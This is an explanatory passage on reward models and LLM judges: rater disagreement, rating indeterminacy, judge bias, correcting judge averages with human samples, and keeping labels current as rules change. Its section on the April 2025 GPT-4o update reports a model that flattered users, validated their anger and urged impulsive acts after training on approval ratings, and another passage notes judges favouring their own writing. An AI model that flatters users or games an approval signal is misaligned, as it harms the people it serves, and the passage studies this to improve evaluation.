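A has about a 60% chance of being chosen when the difference in means is 0.25 and the combined standard deviation is 1, and the same chance when they are 2.5 and 10. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the scale, however many are collected. Raters also compare only answers to the same prompt, so the scale could differ between prompts. A wider spread on one prompt than on another may therefore reflect only a difference in scale.

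The remedy that Fang and colleagues published in May 2026 adds two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to individual answers. These could be "at least acceptable" and "good". Let the thresholds for them be 0 and 1, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that match the shares of people who say yes to each. Then

standard deviation = (1 − 0) / (z₁ − z₂)

and the mean is z₁ times the standard deviation. If 84% call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% still call it good, z₁ is about 0.5, the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is still 1. The second answer is just as good on average but more divisive. (The fixed cut-offs in Zhang and colleagues' graded labels also help to set the scale.)

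With anchors, small models trained on MultiPref scored 78% to 82% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the normal-curve model without anchors. The gains were less consistent on PPE-P, where one anchored model scored 58.2%, below the plain Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%. Results changed little when only half of the anchor labels were available.

These results don't yet show that anchors measure human disagreement. Fang and colleagues derived the anchor labels from the scores of another reward model or a model judge, and the models they compared against had no access to those scores. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying a stronger model. A better test would be to ask many people whether each answer is acceptable and whether it is good, and compare the predicted spread with the spread of their judgements.

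*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. Training raises the probability that the chosen answer's rating exceeds the rejected one's. This design produced the largest gain. With a 32-billion-parameter language model, it averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. Adding labels of good, normal or bad, which are meant to tie the ratings to absolute quality, raised or lowered the average by less than one point at every model size.

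A distribution with two peaks can represent disagreement between raters, as the paper argues, but comparisons alone don't determine which answer is divisive. If A always gets 5 on a scale from 1 to 9, while B gets 1 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4, A wins 60% of the time. A also wins 60% of the time if B always gets 5 and A gets 9 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Benchmark accuracy doesn't show which distribution is right either, because it only measures how often the model picks the preferred answer.

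### Giving the reward model the context

If the hidden context is known, the developer can include it in the input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the task into identifying the context and then judging the answers in that context. They prove that the total error is at most the sum of the errors from the two steps.

Suppose the person panicking about a presentation is a nervous student, for whom the warm answer's true score is 2 points higher than the blunt one's. Given that context, the reward model would estimate a difference of 1.5, so its error in judging the answers is 0.5. If it instead scores the answers as if the user were a busy manager and estimates −1, the wrong context adds another 2.5, for a total error of 3. Finding out who is asking would then be more useful than collecting more preference labels.

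The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. A reward model that isn't given the context can't predict the preference better than chance. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the better essay depends on whether the user wants facts about nutrition or about the food industry.

Existing models did better when given the context but did not always take full account of it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these examples outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B at judging answers in context. Pitis and colleagues also found that 16 to 32 of a user's choices were enough to infer a useful profile.

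These results are from 2024 and the examples are artificial. The researchers designed them so that the preference was easy to judge once the context was known, and a context such as "prefers the essay with nutritional facts" nearly states the answer. Specific criteria worked better than descriptions of a situation, which worked better than one profile for all of a user's requests. Real users seldom state such precise criteria. Context also can't settle disagreements between readers who all know it.

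### Models of groups and individuals

Another option is to train the reward model to account for who is judging. *PrefPalette* does this for 45 Reddit communities, using the difference between upvotes and downvotes in place of raters' labels. It uses a large model to rewrite comments with more or less of an attribute, such as formality, and trains small models on these versions to recognise each attribute. It then trains a preference model to weight the attributes differently for each community. Scholarly communities favoured longer comments, support groups favoured empathy, and communities built around conflict favoured sarcasm and directness.

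The paper reports average accuracy 46.6% higher than GPT-4o's, presumably in relative terms. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4o had only a prompt, while PrefPalette's developers sampled up to 100,000 pairs of comments per community. Votes also depend on who sees a comment and when, and a community's average can hide a split like the students' on a smaller scale.

Modelling individuals avoids that problem but leaves much less data per model. Developers usually have to assume that people differ in only a few ways, or retrain only part of the model for each person. They also need a rater ID with every label. In PRISM-X, a personalised model barely outscored one trained on everyone's feedback.

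### Whether to personalise, show the spread or decide by rule

The students show what each approach can gain. The table gives the value of each policy to each group.

| Policy | Well-off students | Low-income students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Everyone gets B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Each student gets A with probability 0.6, otherwise B | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
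| Each student gets the answer they prefer | 0.60 | 1 | 0.76 |

Nobody loses under personalisation in the last row, but that row assumes that the chatbot always knows which group a student belongs to. If it is right 80% of the time for both groups, the average falls to 0.67, below the 0.70 from giving everyone B. It would have to be right at least 87% of the time to do better than that. Mistakes lower the average so much because a low-income student who is given A gets nothing from it.

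Halpern and colleagues raise a different objection, that extreme personalisation can reinforce biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation. For example, a chatbot tailored to someone who always wants to be told they are right could end up always agreeing with them. They argue that a few distinct reward models preserve variety without tailoring answers so closely.

Representing the spread also has limits. Choosing answers at random in proportion to the votes keeps a chatbot's stories varied, but it serves the students badly, because most low-income students would still get A. Showing both answers, or adding one line about the grant to A, would probably serve them better. Pitis and colleagues object that a distribution of values leaves it unclear which answer suits a particular user, and would rather make the context explicit. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that developers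 often don't have the context, for example when raters interpret the instructions differently without anyone noticing. Both points are fair, and a predicted spread may be most useful for finding where context is missing.

The third approach is to set a rule, such as "mention any aid the student might qualify for". A rule treats users consistently and doesn't require the chatbot to guess their income. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses any request that anyone considers unsafe. Such a rule keeps the majority from outvoting a minority, but it can let one nervous rater block a harmless answer. Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested subjects. They add that too many refusals make a system less useful, and that apparently neutral wording can still favour one side.

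### Choosing a method by the cause of disagreement

No experiment has compared all these methods on labels with known causes of disagreement, so the choices below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Why raters disagree | What to do |
|---|---|
| The prompt has several meanings | Record the intended meaning and give it to the reward model, or train the chatbot to ask |
| They imagine readers with different knowledge | Add the intended reader to the input |
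| They prefer different lengths or formats | Let users choose, with a default based on soft labels |
| They have different artistic tastes | Keep several reward models, or personalise if each person has given enough labels |
| They disagree about risk or refusal | Set a written rule, and use the spread to find cases for review |
| Some missed a factual error | Check the facts and correct the labels |
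| Some have no opinion, or answered carelessly | Remove those labels or give them less weight |

Disagreements between raters need different treatment depending on their cause, even when the votes are identical. If three of five raters prefer an answer because they missed a wrong dose, a soft label of 0.6 would preserve the mistake, and a personalised model would learn which users don't notice wrong doses. But if those three prefer the answer because they like short answers, correcting their labels would erase a real preference.

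When the cause of a disagreement between raters is unknown, a developer should keep every vote with its rater ID instead of reducing the votes to a majority verdict. The developer can then sample the split pairs, ask the raters for their reasons, and have them score each answer separately. In the admissions example, a few dozen of these scores would probably be enough to show that some students found answer A worthless.

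## Checking a model that judges in people's place

Developers can afford to ask people about a few dozen split pairs, but usually not to have them read 10,000 summaries of the council's report. Many therefore use a model judge for most of the rating and check its ratings against people's on a sample.

Developers usually check a judge model by having several people rate each text in a sample, taking the majority rating as the gold label, and counting how often the judge gives the same label. This works when each text has one right rating. For example, if a summary says that a street closes in March and the report says May, a judge that passes the summary has made a mistake. The check works badly when careful readers can defend either label, as with the 558-minute running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy.

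### When more than one rating is reasonable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where more than one rating of a text is reasonable under the instructions. A rater who finds both "supported" and "unsupported" reasonable but may give only one answer might pick "unsupported" to be cautious, while a judge model that also accepts both might usually output "supported". The usual check counts this difference as the judge's error.

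Their model splits a forced choice into two steps. The rater first arrives at a response set, which contains every answer she finds reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the set can be only Yes, only No, or both. She then picks one answer from the set. In symbols,

O = Fθ

where θ is the share of raters with each response set, F is the probability of picking each answer from each set, and O is the share of raters who pick each answer.

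Suppose the question is whether a chatbot's reply is offensive. Of the people asked, 20% find only Yes reasonable, 30% only No and 50% both. Those who find both reasonable pick Yes 20% of the time. Then

share picking Yes = 1 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.30

The table compares these people with two judges, J and K. A judge's percentages come from running it many times on the same reply.

| | Only Yes | Only No | Both | Picks Yes when both are reasonable | Picks Yes overall | Yes is in the response set |
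|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| Judge J | 20% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 65% | 70% |
| Judge K | 30% | 70% | 0% | – | 30% | 30% |

Judge J has the same response sets as people and differs only in which answer it picks when both are reasonable. Judge K has quite different response sets but happens to pick Yes as often as people do. Most people pick No, so the gold label is No, and K matches it far more often than J does. Suppose the developer wants to block any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call offensive. Based on people's response sets, 70% could reasonably call this reply offensive, so it should be blocked. J would block it, but K would let it through, even though K did better on the usual check against the gold label.

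This example assumes that the developer cares about which answers people find reasonable. For a company that wants to reproduce which answer its moderators pick, K is the better judge of this reply. People who find both answers reasonable but pick No 80% of the time may have a mild preference that the response set doesn't record. Guerdan and colleagues take the response sets as their target, which suits a safety filter better than a ranking of poems.

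### Recovering response sets from forced choices

A developer who has only forced choices can't infer the response sets from them. The 30% who picked Yes could all have found only Yes reasonable, as with K. At the other extreme, everyone could have found both answers reasonable and picked Yes 30% of the time. The share of people who find Yes reasonable could therefore be anything from 30% to 100%, and collecting more forced choices wouldn't narrow the range. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), a preprint of the same work, proves more generally that infinitely many values of θ fit the same O unless the task tells raters what to do in a tie. It also adds an error term for careless raters, which makes θ even harder to recover.

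The simplest remedy is to add a third option, such as "either answer is reasonable", and tell raters to choose it whenever it applies. Each response set then has its own answer, so O equals θ. Raters can instead mark every reasonable answer, a format described in the section on choosing raters.

If a developer already has thousands of forced choices, a small extra sample can help. Suppose 100 people give both a forced choice and a response set for replies like the one above. Of the 70 who pick No, 40 also mark Yes as reasonable, or 57%. The developer can then estimate, for the older data,

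share finding Yes reasonable = share picking Yes + 0.57 × share picking No

which gives 0.30 + 0.57 × 0.70 = 0.70 for the example. In the preprint's experiments, 100 such paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets. But those experiments used one value of the 57% figure for every text in a task. For a reply about the weather that everybody labels as inoffensive, the formula would still give 57%, which is absurd. A developer should estimate the figure separately for clear and borderline texts.

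### How much worse the chosen judge can be

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen using standard forced-choice checks performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

The preprint's comparison used eight models and tasks covering attributes such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. Every text had at least three human ratings. The researchers ran each judge ten times per text, then measured how often its decisions to allow or suppress a text matched people's, and how far its estimate of an attribute's frequency was from people's.

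The existing datasets had no human response sets, so the researchers assumed a range of values, taken from the judge models, for how often people who pick the negative label also find the positive one reasonable. The 31% is therefore the worst result under assumptions that nobody had tested on those people, and it shows how large the loss from a standard check can be, rather than its usual size. Asking human raters for response sets on the same 11 tasks would resolve much of the uncertainty.

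When only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distribution of answers instead of the majority label. Their preferred measure, a version of Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises a judge most for rarely giving an answer that people often give. This helps in many of their tests, but it would still favour the wrong judge in the example above, giving K a perfect score of 0 and J a worse score of 0.25.

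### What high agreement means for recent judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models in March and April 2026. Two of their benchmarks are especially useful to compare. MT-Bench has pairs of answers with experts' preferences, and JudgeBench has items labelled for objective correctness. The table shows seven of the judges. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and position bias is the difference between the first answer's share of wins and one half.

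| Judge | MT-Bench: match with people | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: kappa | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.125 |
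| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.192 |

Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between the match rate and kappa, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If A, B and "tie" were equally common, guessing would give 33% agreement, and a match rate of 85% would mean a kappa of about 0.78. The match rate excludes pairs that people called a tie. Kappa presumably includes them, which would lower it because judges and people often disagree about ties. Rating indeterminacy is also most likely in ties, so a match rate that excludes them will overstate how well the judge performs.

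The two benchmarks also rank the judges differently. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Most of the judges score almost the same on MT-Bench, so small differences move a model several places. The benchmarks also test different abilities, because a judge can predict which answer people like, as MT-Bench requires, without knowing which one is correct, as JudgeBench requires. A developer should test a judge on texts and questions close to its intended use rather than rely on a good result on a public benchmark. All three benchmarks in the study were in English, and the researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so the same models may behave differently in other languages or with reasoning switched on.

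### Different verdicts from the same judge

A language model acting as a judge can give the same text different ratings because it usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

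A model's consistency also depends on the attribute it judges. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on news summaries. For two of them, Qwen 3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, agreement between runs was good on coherence and factual consistency but very poor on fluency. The poor fluency result may partly come from the measure, since Krippendorff's alpha can be low when nearly every summary deserves the same score. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

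Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. The next table shows how well the three judges recognised factual inconsistencies in summaries. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | One run, average | Majority of three runs | No random choice |
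|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The majority verdict from repeated runs is more likely than a single run to match the verdict that the judge gives most often. If a judge prefers answer A in 70% of runs, the majority favours A 78% of the time with three runs and 92% of the time with 11. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that 11 runs were enough, on average, for the majority to match the verdict from 50 runs 95% of the time. The study tested two small OpenAI models, and on average 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict. The 29 pairs of answers were deliberately close in quality, so pairs with an obvious winner would need fewer repeats.

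Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs can't correct a judge that is usually wrong, and it also discards information. A judge's verdicts may split 70:30 because the text is ambiguous. When more than one rating can be reasonable (rating indeterminacy), the developer wants to compare that split with the split among human raters.

Girrbach and colleagues also get more detail from a single run. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a developer can average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, the result is 4.4. The average is the same every time and breaks many of the ties that whole-number scores produce. With whole-number scores on a five-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored the better answer higher in only 50.1% of pairs, but equal or higher in 92.6%. However, the weighted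 score depends on well-calibrated probabilities, and some judges' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Many commercial providers don't release the probabilities.

Averages over many texts vary much less than single ratings. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated each of GPT-4o mini's ratings ten times on samples of 200 texts. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. They were narrow enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

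### Position, length and a judge's own writing

A model judge can be highly consistent and still strongly biased. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of any judge tested (0.992) but a position bias of 0.192. This means one position won about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared in both positions equally often. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

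Order can affect a judge's verdicts even when its position bias is near zero. If the judge favours the first answer on half of the close pairs and the second on the other half, these tendencies cancel out. The developer should also count how often swapping the order of a pair changes the verdict. The median rate among 16 of Norman and colleagues' judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. A common precaution is to run the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

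Conflicting verdicts can also give a rough error rate without human labels. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) proposes two methods. The first assumes that each verdict is wrong with probability e, whichever answer comes first, and that the two errors are independent. The verdicts then conflict with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 18% of pairs produce a conflict, e is 10%. The second method uses repeated comparisons and is for judges whose error rate depends on the order. Neither method can detect a mistake that a judge makes every time, such as always preferring the more flattering answer.

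Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, but this figure may not measure position bias. The order of the answers was random in each of the 50 trials, so a judge that always preferred the same answer should have chosen the first position about half the time. On eight questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in every trial. Either it ignored the content of those answers completely, or the verdicts refer to particular answers rather than positions. In the second case, the figure could reflect a preference for one model's writing, possibly GPT-4o-mini's own, since it wrote one answer in each pair.

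Bias towards longer answers seems to have become a smaller problem. In Norman and colleagues' study, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though they caution that they used only one set of instructions. A judge that favoured length could also show no correlation if the longer answers in the sample were slightly worse. The test suggested earlier for human raters, padding some answers without adding information, works for these judges too.

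There is less evidence so far on whether judges favour their own output. Norman and colleagues did not test for this, but they cite *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). To check a particular judge, a developer needs people's verdicts on the same pairs of answers. A judge that picks its own answers over a rival's 65% of the time may be fair if people also pick them 65% of the time. If people pick them only 50% of the time, the 15-point gap may arise because the judge recognises its own text or because it rewards a style it also writes in. Either way, it shouldn't be the only judge in a contest that includes its own answers.

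As with human raters, using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

### Correcting the judge's average with a human sample

A judge with a known bias can still be useful for estimating an average. Suppose it rates 10,000 summaries and passes 80%. The sampling error is only 0.4 percentage points, but that figure assumes the judge is perfectly accurate. *LLMs Judging LLMs* points out that all evaluations without human scores count the uncertainty from sampling but ignore the uncertainty about the judge.

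The developer therefore has people rate a separate random sample of 400 summaries, which the judge also rates. The judge passes 324 (81%) and people pass 276 (69%). The judge's average is 12 points too high on this sample, so

corrected pass rate = 80% + (69% − 81%) = 68%

The precision of the corrected rate depends on how often people and the judge disagree. If people rejected 60 summaries that the judge passed and passed 12 that it rejected, the standard error is about 2.1 points. Using the 400 human ratings alone would give 2.3 points, so the judge adds very little precision. If people and the judge had disagreed on only 20 summaries, 16 in one direction and four in the other, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. Matching that with human ratings alone would take about 1,200 ratings.

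A judge that approves almost everything is expensive to correct. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a research group at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 models that checked each other's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most of them nearly always approved the feedback, whether or not it was correct. Suppose such a judge approves 95% of correct feedback and 80% of incorrect feedback, and 60% of the feedback is correct. It will approve 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89%. A developer who knows both rates from human labels can recover the true share:

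(0.89 − 0.80) / (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.60

But the denominator is so small that a one-point error in the 89% changes the answer by nearly seven points. AICET corrected the judges with regression on human-labelled examples, which reduced the largest error more than combining several models did.

All of these corrections move the judge's average towards the human one, so they make the result worse if the human labels are invalid. If a judge had flagged factual errors in 20% of the authoritative answers in Hosking and colleagues' study, its estimate would have been close to the researchers' own figure of 24.6%. A correction based on the crowd's labels would have lowered it to about 2%, with a narrow confidence interval.

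The same problem arises in the example of the offensive reply. Correcting J's 65% to people's 30% accurately estimates how many people pick Yes, but 70% of people find Yes reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues raise this concern about prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combines a few human ratings with many from a judge.

A correction also applies only to the average score of the set of texts from which the human sample was drawn. It doesn't show which of the 10,000 summaries the judge passed by mistake. And if the judge scores one system 20 points too high and another four points too high, subtracting the average error of 12 points from both can leave their ranking wrong, so each system needs its own human sample.

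### A checking procedure

No published study tests a complete procedure. The order below combines recommendations from this section's sources with the reasoning above, and uses the council summaries as the example.

1. Decide what the ratings are for. Blocking misleading summaries requires correct verdicts on individual texts, while reporting a pass rate requires only a good average.
2. Settle what raters should do when two answers are reasonable. Write a rule, add a third option or let them mark every reasonable answer, and give the judge the same choice.
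3. Test the judge by itself. Run it at least three times on the same summaries, reword the instructions without changing their meaning, and swap the order of any pairs. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) puts this step before any comparison with people and asks for a reliability above 0.7.
4. Draw a random sample of the summaries that the judge will really rate, including some from every system. Have several people rate each one, and have somebody check the facts against the report separately.
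5. Compare the judge with people, using response sets where they exist and a chance-corrected measure where they don't. Compare people with each other too. A kappa of 0.5 may be as much as anyone can expect if two people reach only 0.5, but it is a bad sign if they reach 0.8.
6. Test for bias with padded summaries, and with the judge's own summaries if it wrote any.
7. Read the cases in which the judge and people disagree, and revise the judge's instructions if they are at fault. Then repeat the comparison on human ratings that played no part in the revision, because the first sample will now make the judge look too good.
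8. Correct the average with the new human ratings and report its uncertainty.
9. Record the judge's exact version, instructions and settings, and check it again when any of them changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares successive releases of the same model for this reason.

How closely the model must agree with people depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A judge that wrongly passes 5% of summaries may be acceptable for comparing two drafts of a prompt, but not for approving summaries that tell shopkeepers about a deadline. If the judge isn't accurate enough to replace people, the developer can use it to pick out the summaries most likely to contain an error and pay people to read those first.

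## Keeping the measure current as texts, readers and rules change

Suppose raters gave one model's summaries an average of 4.0 out of 5 last year and gave its successor's 3.9 this year. The successor may be slightly worse, or the raters may have become stricter. Labels that were valid when people gave them can go out of date because readers come to expect more, training exploits whatever raters reward, someone rewrites the rules, or a developer replaces the model judge.

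### Readers who expect more

A rater who has mostly seen clumsy machine summaries may give a 4 to one that is fluent and accurate. After a year of reading better ones, she may give the same summary a 3. Researchers would need ratings of the same texts made several years apart to show this shift directly. The evidence below is less direct.

Participants in the original PRISM study tended to like numbered lists and answers that ended in a question. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update in March 2026 that cut teaser phrases such as "If you want…", and another in May 2026 that made answers shorter, with fewer bullet points. Readers may have tired of these habits, but the models may also have overused them. Someone whose taste never changed could like lists when they appear in one answer out of ten and dislike them when they appear in nine. Most participants in PRISM-X still agreed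 with what they had said two years earlier about what they wanted from AI, though a person can go on wanting "clear answers" while her idea of a clear answer changes.

There is firmer evidence that people's uses of the models changed. In May 2025, OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen a year earlier. The company later added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests, as *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* explains. Even if the labels on older prompts are all still right, those prompts may cover too little of what people now ask.

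New tests also become outdated. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card Sensitive Conversations*, OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates on them don't represent ordinary use. Once models handle those cases well, the tests will no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version's replies flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

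OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers in ChatGPT. The company considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

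This is OpenAI's own early assessment. It includes no results for the same update without the thumbs data, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from that data. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and it suspects that memory made some cases worse. In an earlier statement, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That fits the thumbs explanation, since a user can enjoy being told to quit her job and regret quitting a month later.

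A small invented calculation shows how such a signal can fail although users judge exactly as before. Suppose the feedback score of an answer equals its usefulness plus half its flattery, and the two vary independently. Among the old model's answers, usefulness has a standard deviation of 1.0 and flattery 0.4. The score then correlates with usefulness at

1.0 / √(1.0² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.98

Training raises whatever the score rewards. Later answers are all about equally useful, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but differ a lot in flattery, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Now the correlation is

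0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.51

A developer who validated the score on the old answers would have had good reason to trust it, but would be wrong to trust it on the new ones.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the change. Results on its test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But that trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly repeated the measure used in training. OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no pre-release test for it and has since added one.

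In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also observed that a single default can't suit all 500 million weekly users. That is true of tone, but it doesn't excuse this update, because validating people's anger or impulsive plans can harm them even if they enjoy it.

### One safety question under two versions of the rules

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. In a hypothetical exchange, a user tells a chatbot that he has lost his job and can't pay his rent, then asks where to buy rope. The chatbot sympathises and names some shops.

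In the version dated 12 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm, and the section's only example was a direct question about suicide methods. Under that wording, a rater could pass the reply about rope because the user never mentions self-harm, or fail it because she suspects what the rope is for. In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) extends the rule to indirect signs of danger and gives this request as an example. Naming the shops is now a violation, and the right response is to express concern and point the user to help. OpenAI also updated the document in September, so the new rule may be older than October.

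A "safe" label from February was therefore a defensible reading of the rules at that time, but it would be a mistake under the October version, even though neither the text nor the reader has changed. If a developer mixes labels from both dates without recording each label's date, the conflict will look like disagreement between raters.

A change in the rules can also change which of two acceptable answers is better. Both versions count writing a flatmate advert that excludes white people as a violation. The example of a good answer was a flat refusal in February and an advert without the exclusion in October. A rater following the February example would prefer the refusal, while one following the October example would prefer the edited advert.

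Such changes are frequent. OpenAI lists updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The December update added principles for users under 18, which OpenAI sums up in *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* as neither condescending to teenagers nor treating them as adults. A reply that is acceptable for an adult may breach these principles for a 15-year-old, so a label now needs to include the user's age as context. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not write a blog post about every update, so anyone who relies on the document has to check the dated versions.

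### Classifiers that take the policy as an input

A conventional safety classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples but is not given the policy used to label them. If the policy changes, developers have to relabel examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that ready-made classifiers such as LlamaGuard come with their own definition of "unsafe".

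In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that take a developer's written policy and a text to classify, and return a verdict with their reasoning (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). To apply a new rule, such as one about indirect signs of self-harm, the developer edits the policy and runs the model again. OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

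In OpenAI's own tests on two public datasets, described in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger safeguard model scored modestly higher than the general model it came from. The measure is F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most violations and raises few false alarms. The larger safeguard model scored 82.9%, compared with 80.4% for the general model, on moderation labels that OpenAI had released in 2022, and 79.3% compared with 76.7% on ToxicChat, a set of queries to a chatbot.

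For the first of them, OpenAI adapted one of its current policies "to account for subsequent changes", presumably to match the definitions behind the 2022 labels. Without that step, a model that followed today's policy perfectly could have lost points for disagreeing with an old rule.

According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reasons about each text, and this reasoning takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, the company used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the texts that need a closer look.

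The model can apply a new sentence in the policy immediately, but nobody knows whether it does so as the policy's writers meant until people label some examples under the new wording. Words such as "gratuitous" remain as vague as they were for human raters.

A developer could still use such a model to find labels that a rule change has made obsolete. She would run it on the stored texts under the old policy and then under the new one, and send every text whose verdict changed back to human raters. She should add a random sample of the unchanged texts, because the model may miss the same cases under both policies.

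### When a new judge replaces the old one

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, published in July 2026, compared two ways of upgrading a judge. One was to use larger versions of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the other was to move through four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. The researchers tested each judge on four datasets with known labels. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the label.

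| Dataset | Smallest Qwen3 | Largest Qwen3 | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, deliberately misleading pairs | 46.3 | 67.8 | GLM-5.1, 90.0 |
| PandaLM, general pairs | 77.9 | 76.9 | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, users' preferences | 62.5 | 68.8 | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2 |
| Judge's Verdict, graded technical answers | 59.5 | 53.0 | GLM-5.1, 68.0 |

A model almost twenty times larger was much better at resisting misleading answers but no better on PandaLM. Between neighbouring sizes, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters produced a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between successive MiniMax releases, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

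Even so, the MiniMax releases may not be interchangeable. Two judges can each be right on 80 of 100 pairs and still disagree on 40 if they are wrong about different ones. The significance test in this study compares how many pairs only the first judge gets right with how many only the second does. In this example both counts are 20, so the test finds no difference, although switching judges would change 40 verdicts.

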